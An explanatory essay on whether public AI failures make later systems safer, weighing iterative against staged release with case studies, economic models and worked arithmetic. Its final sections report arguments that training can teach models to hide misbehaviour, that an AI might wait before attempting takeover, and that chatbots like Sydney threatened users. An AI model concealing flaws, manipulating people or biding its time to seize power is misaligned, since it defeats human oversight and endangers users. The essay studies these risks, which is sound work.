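# Do visible AI failures make later AI safer? Fast release, cautious release and the evidence on learning from failure

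## The two claims and who makes them

People who work on AI safety and policy disagree about whether public AI failures make later systems safer. Some hold that early, minor failures teach users, developers and governments to be careful before AI systems control anything important. Others expect developers to fix each failure and the public to laugh and forget it, so that people come to trust systems whose later failures will be harder to see and do far more harm.

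Some AI failures are easier to see from outside than others. New York City's chatbot for local businesses made headlines for advising them to break the law. Anyone who knew the law could see that its answers were wrong. Epic, a company that sells medical-records software, built a tool to predict sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to an infection. The tool looked accurate in internal validation, then missed two thirds of sepsis cases in hospitals. When it missed a patient, it gave no alert, just as it would for a patient who did not have sepsis.

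Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss both cases in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They trace the sepsis tool's trouble to one of its inputs, information on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In validation, the model was therefore relying on diagnoses that doctors had already made. The tool also swamped physicians with false alarms, which they could hardly fail to notice, while the patients it missed were out of sight. Reducing the false alarms would not necessarily have helped the tool catch those patients.

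The chatbot's bad advice was a *visible failure*, one that people outside the development team can see and recognise as a failure. A missed sepsis case is a *hidden failure*, one that shows no sign when it happens or that people mistake for success. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, through luck or because a last safeguard worked, as when a pharmacist catches a wrong dose that a chatbot suggested. A *warning shot* is a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that could prompt action against a larger danger. The break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 may be one.

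*Iterative deployment* means releasing successive systems to the public and using what happens to make the next one safer. *Staged release* means giving access in steps, to more people or with more capability each time, with a check between steps at which the developer can decide to stop. Iterative deployment doesn't require this check, but a developer can do both at once.

### "Move fast and break things"

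The case for learning in public is older than the current AI industry. Its best-known slogan, "move fast and break things", was Facebook's mantra in its startup years (Meyer, 2023, *Big Tech goes back to moving fast and breaking things*). Hoffmann (2014), in *Reckoning with a Decade of Breaking Things*, quotes a blunter form: "unless you are breaking some stuff you are not moving fast enough." When Facebook sold shares to the public in 2012, its founder Mark Zuckerberg presented this to investors as a method, arguing that engineers should release small changes quickly and learn from them. He said the company had built a testing framework that could try out thousands of versions of the site at a time.

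Fast release makes sense for a website. Users see a broken page at once, the company can replace the faulty code for everybody, and a photo that fails to load for an hour does nobody lasting harm. Suppose an error costs a fixed sum for every hour it stays live. If engineers can fix it within an hour, the total stays small even when errors are common, and weeks of testing beforehand would cost more than they saved. If the fix takes a month, the same error costs about seven hundred times as much.

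Facebook faced this trade-off itself when it moved to phones. Zuckerberg told Fortune (2013) that a bug in a mobile app had to wait a month for the next release, "so you have to spend more time testing." The company tested more because its repairs had become slower, not because it had become more timid.

In 2014, at Facebook's developer conference in San Francisco, Zuckerberg replaced the slogan with "Move fast with stable infra" (infrastructure) because fixing the bugs "was slowing us down," he said in remarks that AP reported. Careless changes at Facebook could also break products that outside programmers had built on top of its own. The company promised these programmers that it would keep core functions such as logging in stable for at least two years and fix bugs within 48 hours, according to BuzzFeed News's *Facebook's "Move Fast, Break Things" Era Is Over*.

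Andrew Bosworth of Facebook, in *Move Fast, Break Things Explained*, took "breaking things" to mean gambling with the company's own success rather than tolerating bugs. He compares the company to a hiker at the top of a hill who has to walk down into a valley to reach higher mountains. His example is Facebook's decision to open a network for college students to everyone, which risked losing the users it already had. This is a fair defence of the slogan, but it covers only cases where the company that takes the gamble is also the one that stands to lose.

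The method works only if people can see the errors, the errors do little harm, and someone can undo them. Epic's tool met none of these conditions. It gave no sign when it missed a case, and a later software update could not undo the harm to a patient whose sepsis went untreated.

### GPT-2 and the quarrel over what it showed

AI developers had their own early argument about release. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) that could write several coherent paragraphs of text. OpenAI withheld the full model because it feared that people would use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), its announcement, listed fake news articles, impersonation, spam and phishing among the possible uses. OpenAI released a much smaller version, with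 117 million parameters. It called the decision to withhold the full model an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

In May OpenAI released a larger version, with 345 million parameters, and shared the two biggest with partners in AI and security research. It now called this "staged release" and said the purpose was to give people time to assess the models, discuss their implications and evaluate the effects after each stage. OpenAI released a version with 774 million parameters in August and the full model in November. The process covered four sizes over nine months, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a survey of release methods, uses it as the standard example.

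OpenAI learned from its partners' research between the stages. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten, and the three largest versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91. OpenAI treated the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the full model. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company judged too low for the detector to be used alone. OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but added that it could not be aware of every threat. Most of what it learned in those nine months came from researchers who looked for problems, and very little came from public failures.

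Six years later, in early 2025, OpenAI gave its own account of the episode in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The document contrasts two pictures of progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. In a "discontinuous" world, AGI arrives in one jump, and developers can only practise for it by treating today's weak systems with "outsized caution". OpenAI said it had handled GPT-2 this way. In a "continuous" world, each system is a modest step from the one before, and developers make the next one safe by learning from the current one. OpenAI said it now believes the continuous picture is right and has adopted iterative deployment for that reason.

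Miles Brundage, who worked on the GPT-2 release and later led policy research at OpenAI, objected publicly (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He argued that the release was already an example of iterative deployment, because OpenAI had released GPT-2 in increments and shared lessons at each step, and that none of the caution rested on a belief that AGI would come suddenly. He worried about how OpenAI might use its new account of the release, which he thought set up a burden of proof under which people who raise concerns need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and otherwise the company will "just keep shipping".

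The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. In the February announcement, OpenAI cited the risk of misuse and the need for publication norms, and made no argument about AGI arriving suddenly. But his account makes the staged release sound a little more planned than it seems to have been. OpenAI at first promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, and in May it recast the decision as a staged release, as MIT Technology Review noted at the time.

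The fact that nothing terrible happened after GPT-2's release is weak evidence for either side. It is consistent with the view of critics in 2019, who called the fears overblown or a publicity stunt, but equally consistent with the precaution having been reasonable given what anybody knew at the time. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, argues that the concerns look silly only in hindsight, and that the point of going step by step was to test them while OpenAI could still stop. Jack Clark, who worked on GPT-2 and is quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, thinks that well-informed forecasts of AI risk do come true eventually, but that forecasters have a poor record on when, at what scale and how badly, which makes their forecasts a shaky basis for policy in the present.

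### Who holds what

OpenAI now argues that deployment itself improves safety, because real use exposes threats that nobody predicted in the laboratory and gradual exposure gives society time to adapt. The argument depends on successive systems being similar enough for lessons from one to apply to the next, and OpenAI concedes that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also says that some future models may be too risky for general release, which it might instead test in secure settings or limit to trusted users. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are minor, and he doubted that OpenAI's systems would follow that pattern.

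Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, regard AI as a technology that will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and they think nobody can reliably identify its risks before deployment. So they recommend resilience, which means preparing in advance to limit the damage when something goes wrong, for example with early-warning systems and mandatory reports of harmful events. They also expect businesses to reject bad systems out of ordinary caution. If a robot stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly, it would be switched off and redesigned long before anyone trusted it with something important. They also object to haste. They blame New York for moving too fast with its chatbot, and they note that self-driving cars needed more than two decades of trial and correction because safety limited how far developers could scale up in each round.

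Others expect no usable warning at all. Narayanan and Kapoor describe, and reject, one version of this view, in which a superintelligent system with bad aims behaves well under observation and will "bide its time" until it has enough power. If this version is right, a clean record in minor jobs is no evidence of what the system will do in a major one. Mowshowitz's version doesn't depend on the system scheming. He expects abrupt changes between models, with old safeguards failing just as failures become more dangerous, and he argues that people who wait for visible harm from an exponentially improving technology will always respond too late.

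A practical compromise between these camps is to look for failures in tests and limited releases, before the public meets them. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of the industry, complained to Nolan that OpenAI was putting systems into the world instead of "properly sandboxing" them, which means trying them first in an isolated environment. Mowshowitz distinguishes open from closed iterative deployment, and thinks a developer can responsibly go faster with the closed kind because the developer has better options if something goes wrong. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long review of large general-purpose AI models, recommends independent audits during a staged release. A neutral board would decide who gets early access, because auditors who depend on the developer for access may hesitate to publish unflattering results.

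The compromise has two known weaknesses. First, tests can miss problems that the public finds within days. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, known as "Sydney", behaved erratically in long conversations, apparently because its developers had not expected anyone to talk to it for more than a handful of turns. Second, a limited release may not stay limited. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* recounts that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, and that somebody leaked the model itself 12 days later.

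### Three questions to ask of a failure

All these positions depend on the same three steps, each of which has to happen for a failure to make anything safer. People who seem to disagree about AI in general often disagree about a particular step.

*Did anyone notice?* People easily noticed the failures of New York's chatbot. They noticed those of Epic's tool only after someone compared the cases where it gave no alert with what happened to the patients. The superintelligence that sceptics describe would fail only when nobody could correct it, so no one would notice the failure in time.

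People who see a harm may still draw the wrong lesson from it, and they can argue for years about its cause. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport, where investigators can usually tie an injury to a faulty product, with social media, where the research on harm remains contested and regulators have been slow to act. GPT-2 is a milder case, in which the people who made it disagree about what they learned from it.

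*Did the resulting change last, and did it carry over to a different kind of failure?* This carrying over is called *transfer*. The "flash crash" of 2010, a stock-market plunge in which automated trading probably played a part, led regulators to introduce new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply. Those curbs may not prepare anyone for an AI failure that doesn't look like a falling price. The hopeful view of early failures requires a good deal of transfer, because lessons from embarrassing chatbot failures would have to prevent disasters from much more capable systems.

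None of the three answers determines how fast a developer should release its models. Brundage defends slow, stepwise release and also believes that each step of GPT-2's release taught something. Mowshowitz doubts that the record of today's models will give warning in time, but he supports releasing them with proper precautions because he thinks doing so does more good than harm. He says iterative deployment could be "great" if developers use it partly to work out when to stop.

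## The case that early failures make later systems safer

The idea that people make technology safer by making mistakes with it predates the argument about AI. In April 1979, days after a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and released radioactive gas, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky defended such risks in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter to the editor of *American Scientist*. Critics of nuclear power wanted a guarantee against accidents. Wildavsky replied that nobody can give one for anything new, and that the steam engine would have failed that test. He wrote that first models are rarely reliable, and that later ones improve because people find the bugs in the early ones. With fewer trials, engineers have fewer mistakes to learn from, and more errors remain.

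Wildavsky turned this into a general theory in his book *Searching for Safety* (1988), which contrasts two strategies. *Anticipation* means predicting and preventing dangers, as a government does when it bans a drug it thinks may be harmful. *Resilience* means coping with dangers once they appear and learning to recover from them. In Wildavsky's account, as summarized in James Short's review essay *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990), resilience grows when many people learn by trying things quickly and independently. Anticipation needs a central authority that slows trials down to prevent errors, an approach Wildavsky called "trial without error".

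Wildavsky also argued that a system stays stable as a whole only if its parts take risks. When one company's product fails, customers can go elsewhere and other companies can avoid the same mistake. If a government shields every company from failure, companies get no practice in adapting, and the next surprise does more damage.

He still wanted some prevention. In the letter he conceded that relying on resilience alone would overload people's ability to respond, so he would guard against the most likely or most dangerous evils and deal with the rest as they came. In the book, as Short reports, he preferred anticipation when people could predict a danger well and knew what to do about it. If they had only one of these, he leaned towards resilience, because prevention might do more harm than good.

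Wildavsky and Wildavsky, in *Risk and Safety*, list knowledge, wealth, communication and organisational capacity as requirements for resilience. A society has to build these up before it knows what it will need them for. A developer that releases a chatbot but employs nobody to read the complaints will not learn from the errors they report.

### Small losses and late control

In *Learning Through Failure* (1992), the organisational scholar Sim Sitkin called his version of the idea "the strategy of small losses". He set conditions for a failure to count as intelligent rather than careless. The Field Guide, an online guide to workplace research, lists five: the action must be carefully planned, its outcome must be uncertain, the failure must be modest in scale, people must respond to it quickly, and they must know the field well enough to learn from it.

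These conditions are stricter than the slogan "move fast and break things". It is hard to tell which change caused a failure if nobody planned the trial, and people learn nothing from a failure they already knew would happen. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 nearly meets all five conditions. Epic's sepsis tool does not, because hospitals could not respond quickly to missed cases they did not know about. The Systems Thinker's *Confronting the Tension Between Learning and Performance* cites Sitkin for a larger claim, that organisations which attend to small problems are more likely to avert big ones, especially where tasks are interconnected. Supporting that claim takes statistics as well as theory, because it is about what organisations actually do.

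David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that when a technology is new, society can change it easily but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This problem is now known as *Collingridge's dilemma*.

Early failures can partly resolve this dilemma by revealing harm while the technology is still easy to change. For this reason, the economist Joshua Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, recommends small-scale experiments with AI rather than a pause in development. But the dilemma also gives a reason to doubt this method, because the trials that reveal a harm may also make people depend on the technology, so that it is already hard to change when the harm is discovered.

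### Two economic models

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models this trade-off mathematically in an economy where each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one, such as generative AI. The new technology makes output grow faster, but it may turn out to have disastrous uses. If the disaster happens, every sector using the technology suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some of those sectors can't switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to give up language models even after it became clear that students were learning less.

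In the simplest case, a planner who wants the most output after subtracting damage should switch a sector to the new technology only when

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g) + (D − 1)N/(ρ − G)]

The left side is the immediate gain, where N is the sector's output with the new technology and O is its output with the old. The right side is the expected loss from a disaster, where μ is the probability that the technology is the disastrous kind, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives if it is, and η is the probability that the sector can't switch back. The bracket is the loss to a sector that can't switch back, which is the old output it gives up plus the damage it suffers beyond what it produces. D is the damage per unit of new output, g and G are the growth rates for the old and new technologies, and ρ is the planner's discount rate.

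The planner learns by waiting, because each year without a disaster lowers μ. The expected loss then shrinks relative to the gain, and more sectors qualify. In their worked example, Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% probability that a disaster is coming and, if it is, an average wait of 20 years before it strikes. From those figures, the probability falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%.

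Acemoglu and Lensman reach a conclusion that seems odd, that a better technology should spread more slowly. Their reasons are that damage grows along with capability, and that a delay of a few years loses little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. The size of the effect depends a good deal on the assumed growth and discount rates. They discount the future at 4% a year, so a permanent stream of damage that starts at 1 and grows by 2.6% a year has a present value of about 71. If the damage grows by 3.8% a year, very near the discount rate, its present value is 500. They ask readers to treat their conclusions with caution, and the result holds only where damage is large. In sectors where the technology would produce more than it destroys, faster growth is a reason to adopt it sooner.

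In this model, private companies adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes that differ by sector, or a "regulatory sandbox" in which low-damage sectors choose when to adopt while the others wait until the risk has fallen.

All of this depends on the model's assumption that time alone reveals whether the technology is dangerous, so the planner learns just as much if nobody uses it. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this as a simplification, since people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They concede that early adoption might help people learn or might raise the risk, and leave both possibilities to future work.

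Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, takes up the possibility that people learn only through use. His model has two periods. Full adoption of AI brings a benefit b in each period and, if AI is harmful, damage d, which is larger than b. The planner starts with a probability μ that AI is harmful. If it is, the chance that the harm shows itself in the first period equals x, the share of the economy that has adopted AI. After a quiet first period, the probability of harm falls to

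μ(1 − x) / [μ(1 − x) + 1 − μ]

With no adoption the planner learns nothing, and with full adoption the planner learns everything. Suppose first that society can reverse its choice. Full adoption is then worth

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

where δ is the weight on the second period. The part b − μd is the expected result of the first period, which may be a loss. The rest is the value of carrying on if no harm appeared, knowing that the planner will stop if it did. Take some illustrative figures that are not from Gans: a benefit of 1, damage of 3, a 35% chance of harm and a weight of 0.9 on the second period. The first period brings an expected loss of 0.05, and the second an expected gain of 0.585. A planner who expects AI to do slightly more harm than good should therefore adopt it everywhere at once, for the sake of what adoption reveals.

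Gans compares this with "lab learning", his name for Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption. The table shows how adoption in the first period differs in his results from adoption under a planner who cannot learn at all.

| | Harm shows only through use | Harm can show in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption is reversible | Faster | No change |
| Adoption is irreversible | Slower for an optimist; faster or unchanged for a pessimist | Slower for an optimist; no change for a pessimist |

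In this table, an optimist is a planner who expects AI to do more good than harm, and a pessimist is one who expects the opposite. A pessimist who can't reverse the decision to adopt AI may still adopt it in part of the economy, because the information gained is worth the expected harm.

In the illustrative figures, the value of learning through use depends heavily on whether adoption is reversible. If it is, keeping AI out of use in the first period and relying on laboratory tests beats full release only if the tests catch more than about 92% of harms. If adoption is irreversible, the planner who learns through use does best by adopting AI in about 46% of the economy, and the expected gain falls from 0.535 to about 0.09. Laboratory tests that catch only 21% of harms would achieve the same gain.

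The two models give different advice mainly because they rest on different assumptions about how harm comes to light and whether society can undo it. Neither model can establish which assumptions fit AI, and the answer probably varies from harm to harm. For example, a lawyer could have found the false advice of New York's chatbot in an afternoon, before anyone used it. Gans argues that laboratory tests work well for products that behave the same way in the laboratory as in use, such as medicines and building materials, and less well where people change their behaviour in response. A test might show that students can cheat with AI, but not how schools and students will have adjusted several years later. This supports OpenAI's claim that real use exposes problems that laboratory tests miss, but only for harms that people can still reverse when they see them.

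Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) propose a middle course in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. A regulator first decides whether an algorithm can go straight to the public or needs a sandbox trial, then uses the results of any trial to decide whether to release or withdraw it. If the trial is realistic enough to show the harm, the regulator gets some of the information that public use would provide and can still stop the release.

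### An illustrative example with four generations

A simple calculation shows when early release pays. The numbers are invented. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a line of AI systems has a certain flaw. If the flaw is there, it costs 1 in the first generation, 10 in the second, 100 in the third and 1,000 in the fourth, until somebody fixes it. Each release leads to a fix with probability q, which is the chance that people notice the failure multiplied by the chance that they then fix it correctly. Write x for 1 − q, the chance that the flaw survives a release. The expected loss over all four generations is

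0.5(1 + 10x + 100x² + 1,000x³)

| Generation | Cost if the flaw is still there | Expected loss at q = 0.8 | Expected loss at q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 100 | 2 | 32 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 4 | 256 |
| Total | | 7.5 | 292.5 |

If the developer instead releases nothing until generation four and relies on tests that catch half of such flaws, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1,000, or 250. Early release has a far lower expected loss than waiting when q = 0.8 and a somewhat higher one when q = 0.2. The two are equal near q = 0.24.

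That threshold is low, and early release just meets it if people notice a third of failures and developers correctly fix three quarters of those. The comparison also favors waiting, because only the developer who waits runs the tests. If a developer releases every generation and runs the same tests before the fourth, the expected loss at q = 0.2 drops to 164.5, and early release has the lower expected loss whenever q is above about 0.07. This assumes that the tests still catch half of the flaws that survived three public releases, which may be optimistic because those flaws are probably harder to find.

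A more serious weakness is that the formula uses the same q for every flaw. Suppose that half of all flaws are easy to see, with q = 0.95, and the other half are nearly invisible, with q = 0.05. The average q is 0.5, but the expected loss is 240, compared with 78 if every flaw had a q of 0.5. Almost all of the 240 comes from the flaws that people rarely notice. The loss can therefore be large even when the average record of fixing failures is good, because releases that remove the visible flaws leave the hidden ones in place.

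The example leaves out the benefits that people forgo while a developer waits. It also leaves out competition. A developer that waits may learn from a rival's failures rather than its own, or may lose customers to a less careful rival. And the example assumes that society can recover from the loss of 1,000. If the fourth-generation failure did irreversible harm, there might be no later generation in which to apply the lesson.

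### What has to be true

*The early losses have to be small.* Wildavsky recommended sampling the unknown "in small doses", and Sitkin's strategy depends on modest failures. Software companies can find it hard to keep losses small. Gans notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users two months after its launch, faster than any earlier technology. Losing a minute to an error is trivial for one person, but across 100 million people it adds up to about 190 years. A company that wants small losses has to limit both the number of users and the seriousness of what the system does.

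Feedback has to be fast, and people have to know how reliable it is. In Gans's model, the absence of visible harm is evidence of safety, because any harm is more likely to be noticed as more people use AI. Suppose a planner starts with a 35% probability of harm and believes wide use has a 90% chance of exposing any harm. After a year with no visible harm, the planner's estimate drops to about 5%. If the chance of exposure is really 10%, the estimate should have dropped only to about 33%. The planner is then much more confident than the evidence justifies, and this error is worst for the harms that are hardest to see.

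The fix also has to carry over to later systems. In the four-generation example, the same flaw persists until somebody repairs it, so a fix in the first generation protects the fourth. If a later system has a different flaw, the earlier fix helps only if developers learned something general from it. This is why Sitkin's condition that people know the field matters, since experience with an old kind of system may not explain how a new kind behaves. Short makes a related objection to Wildavsky, who put more weight on experience than on basic science. Short argues that people will struggle to predict the next failure without a theory of why something failed, and that much of the effort should therefore go into research.

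Developers and governments need enough time between generations to use what they learn. Acemoglu and Lensman formalize this condition in a model. The tax they recommend covers the expected damage that companies ignore, which falls as the disaster becomes less likely and rises as the technology becomes more capable. The tax fades to zero only if λ, the rate at which the danger would reveal itself, is greater than G, the rate at which the technology improves. In their worked example λ is 5% and G is at most 3.8%, so the tax does fade. If capability grew by 10% a year and nothing else changed, the expected damage would eventually keep rising, even after many years without a disaster.

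Their example also gives society decades to respond, while AI developers release new models within months. GPT-2's staged release left enough time for a few groups of researchers to report back, but laws take longer. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* describes the "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to move faster than the laws and regulations that apply to it. A developer may be able to patch a model before the next release while a legislature is still debating the previous model.

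### Wildavsky's critics and the victims of caution

Short accepts that people learn a great deal from trials, but he thinks Wildavsky overstated their value. Wildavsky argued that society keeps getting safer even though it keeps introducing new hazards, so the safety that new things bring must outweigh their dangers. Short answers that many "new" hazards had always existed, and scientists found them by monitoring health and the environment more carefully. He gives this monitoring some of the credit for longer lives. Governments did much of it in anticipation of harm, and might have done less under the policies Wildavsky preferred.

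Short also doubts that companies behave as the theory requires. To learn from an error, a company has to admit it and pay to correct it, and it often has short-term reasons not to. He adds that governments also cut corners and conceal information, and that unions and professionals look after their own interests too. In the four-generation example, concealment lowers q because it reduces both the chance that others notice a failure and the chance that anyone fixes it properly.

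Trial and error also raises a question of fairness, because the people harmed by an error are often not the people who made it. Wildavsky counted total benefits and harms and said little about who received them. A company may gain the profits and knowledge from a release while its users bear the harm. Short thinks a vague promise of future benefits is unlikely to reassure the people who are harmed.

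The most important point for catastrophic risks is that some damage can't be repaired. Short worried in 1990 that accumulated abuse might be pushing the natural environment close to a point from which it could not recover. He also pointed out that Wildavsky's trust in backup parts and competing companies is justified only if they fail independently. The sociologist Charles Perrow had argued that in complex, tightly connected systems one failure can set off others. If many companies build their products on the same AI model, one flaw may appear in all of them at once, and customers won't avoid it by switching from one of these products to another.

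Wildavsky's side makes the serious reply that caution also hurts people, and that its victims are harder to see. People can identify a patient killed by a new drug, but not one who died because the drug came five years late. Wildavsky and Wildavsky complain that supporters of the precautionary principle, the rule that governments should act against serious threats before the science is certain, simply assume that their regulations do no harm to health. *Risks in the Modern World*, from CEI, an American group that campaigns against regulation, attributes to Aaron Wildavsky the test that safety rules should save more people than they kill. He also addressed fairness in the 1979 letter, where he argued that paying extra for safer energy hurts poor people most, because they need cheap resources to improve their lives.

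Wildavsky and Wildavsky rely heavily on the fact that people in rich countries live longer, which they credit to capitalism and its constant trial and error. They quote an estimate that a 15% rise in income reduces risk for a 45-year-old factory worker about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. But rich countries also have clean water, public health services and safety laws, so comparing them with poor countries can't show how much of the gain came from taking risks. If wealth does make people safer, that supports releasing technologies that create wealth, but it doesn't show that people learn enough from the failures of those technologies to prevent worse ones.

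The reply also leaves open what to do about rare disasters. In *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats*, Baum (2015) found resilience and conventional risk analysis about equally suitable for threats that nobody can foresee or measure, although supporters of resilience often recommend it for such threats.

Counting the cost of delay makes early release easier to justify in the four-generation example. If the first three generations would have brought benefits worth 50, waiting costs 300 instead of 250, and early release breaks even at a q of about 0.19 instead of 0.24. But if people notice and fix only one flaw in ten, those benefits would have to be worth 160 to justify early release, which is more than the combined cost of a flaw that goes unfixed through all three generations.

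## The case that visible failures leave hidden ones in place

In the four-generation example, early release is worthwhile if people notice and fix enough flaws before the stakes rise. Critics doubt that they will, for several reasons that are often treated as one. The *selection* argument is that developers fix the failures they can see, leaving those nobody can see. The *misreading* argument is that everyone sees the early failures, but they look so clumsy that people feel reassured. The *misdirection* argument is that a failure alarms people, but they blame the wrong cause or decide that the solution is more AI.

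Each problem needs its own remedy. Better tests would reveal some hidden flaws, for instance, but they wouldn't stop the public from laughing at what the tests find.

### Selection

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people want), set out the selection argument in a 2022 essay, "Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails". Engineers normally try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth reasons that if this works for advanced AI, humanity will probably survive, so most of the danger lies in the cases where it doesn't work. He still uses the argument; "Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?", a later reply, recounts how he cited the essay against a proposal for building AI that accepts correction.

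Wentworth gives the example of a software executive who pays programmers a bonus when fewer error messages reach the management dashboard. The easiest way to earn the bonus is to stop the program from reporting its errors. Customers have as much trouble as before, but the executive sees an improvement. Wentworth thinks developers do something similar when they train a model on human ratings of its answers. The training rewards whatever looks good to the raters, including mistakes they overlook. He grants that it fixes some problems, but expects the rest to become harder to see. Researchers have since found that training can teach a model to conceal misbehaviour instead of giving it up.

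The weaker form of this argument is that repairs leave hidden flaws as they were, and the stronger form is that repairs turn some visible flaws into hidden ones. To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose a new AI system has 90 visible flaws and 10 hidden ones, and that in each generation developers fix 80% of the remaining visible flaws and 5% of the remaining hidden ones.

| Generations of repair | Visible flaws | Hidden flaws | Total | Hidden flaws as a share of the total |
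|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| 1 | 18 | 9.5 | 27.5 | 35% |
| 2 | 3.6 | 9.0 | 12.6 | 71% |
| 3 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 9.3 | 92% |

Over three generations, the number of visible flaws falls by 99% and the number of hidden flaws by only 14%, so nearly all the remaining flaws are hidden. Defenders of early release would point out that the total still falls by 91%, from a hundred flaws to nine. Other things being equal, anyone would rather use the later system.

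So selection alone doesn't make a system more dangerous. Even if each hidden flaw does a hundred times as much harm as a visible one, total harm still falls by 21%. The result changes if people use the system more because they see it fail less. Suppose they use it ten times as much after three generations, and harm grows in proportion to use. The harm from visible flaws still falls by 92%, but the harm from hidden flaws rises to more than eight times its original level. If a hidden flaw does ten times as much harm as a visible one, total harm more than quadruples. The weaker claim is therefore worrying only if people rely on the system much more when they see fewer failures.

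The stronger claim is worrying even if use stays the same. If one in ten repairs to visible flaws only hides the flaw, the number of hidden flaws rises from 10 to about 17 over the three generations, while visible flaws fall as before. An outsider who counted complaints couldn't tell this case from the one in the table.

Some failures stay hidden for reasons unrelated to repair. Wentworth mentions leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly and passed every engine test anyone thought to run. Its harm to people's brains became clear only after decades of use on a huge scale. In the terms of Gans's model, the harm emerged only through use, and nobody could reverse it for people who had already breathed the lead.

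An AI system could also hide a flaw by waiting. In *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) asked other researchers what event might make many governments and AI researchers take the danger seriously. He doubted that it would be a failed attempt by an AI to seize power, because he thought few systems would be capable enough to frighten people but too weak to succeed, and a system in that range would probably see that it should wait.

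One respondent predicted that many visible failures would come first, with AI employees embezzling money, AI assistants threatening their users and AI soldiers deserting. Developers would eliminate these one by one until "only the patient+treacherous failures" remained. Critics of early release can quote that phrase, but the full reply is more hopeful. The respondent expected the earlier failures to convince most people that the problem was serious, and thought that whether this prepared them for the patient failures would depend on how willing they were to generalise.

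Critics objected that Wentworth treats trial and error as either working or failing, when it can work to any degree. A technique that fixes some problems and hides others might still be enough if making AI safe turns out to be moderately hard. Wentworth replied that such in-between cases are rare, and that companies will fix whatever their customers complain about without help from safety researchers. His reply gives those researchers a reason to work on hidden flaws, but it isn't an argument against learning from visible ones, which he assumes companies will do anyway.

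*Creating worlds where iterative alignment succeeds* (2022) makes a better objection, that what people do now affects whether trial and error will work later. In the example, the 5% repair rate for hidden flaws isn't fixed. Raising the repair rate for visible flaws from 80% to 95% would still leave the system with 8.6 flaws after three generations, while raising the rate for hidden flaws from 5% to 30% would leave it with 4.1. Wentworth partly agrees, since the reason he values research that tries to read what is going on inside a model is that it makes hidden problems visible.

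### Misreading

People can see a failure and still learn the wrong thing from it. In *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, the essayist Gwern considers people who say they will worry about deceptive AI once there has been a warning shot. By Gwern's definition, a warning shot does no harm, so anyone can dismiss it as a minor bug. Whether an event was a warning is therefore "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", and people who demand a warning shot have not said what would convince them.

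Gwern expects the first attempts at manipulation to look "amateurish, incompetent, and perhaps even adorable", because the systems making them will be weak. Adults laugh when a small child threatens to kill them because they know nearly all children grow up into ordinary adults, but nobody has similar reason to be confident about how AI systems will turn out. Microsoft patched Sydney after it threatened users. People who enjoyed the threats set them to music and joked about them. Hardly anyone was interested when later models proved able to imitate Sydney.

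The argument depends on a narrow definition of "warning shot". Most people would allow that a warning shot can do some harm, and they are unlikely to find a failure adorable if it has killed someone. Gwern's point applies best to threats, lies and escape attempts by systems that couldn't carry them through. It also applies to near misses, which people can read as narrow escapes or as proof that the danger was exaggerated. If they keep choosing the second reading, the result is *normalisation of deviance*, the gradual acceptance of a known departure from safe practice because no disaster has followed it.

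Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to halt the race to build superintelligence, describe a related pattern in *The Lemoine Effect*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. They argue that the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm too early, and others rightly dismiss it. By the time the technology has improved enough to justify the alarm, people have learned to treat that worry as foolish.

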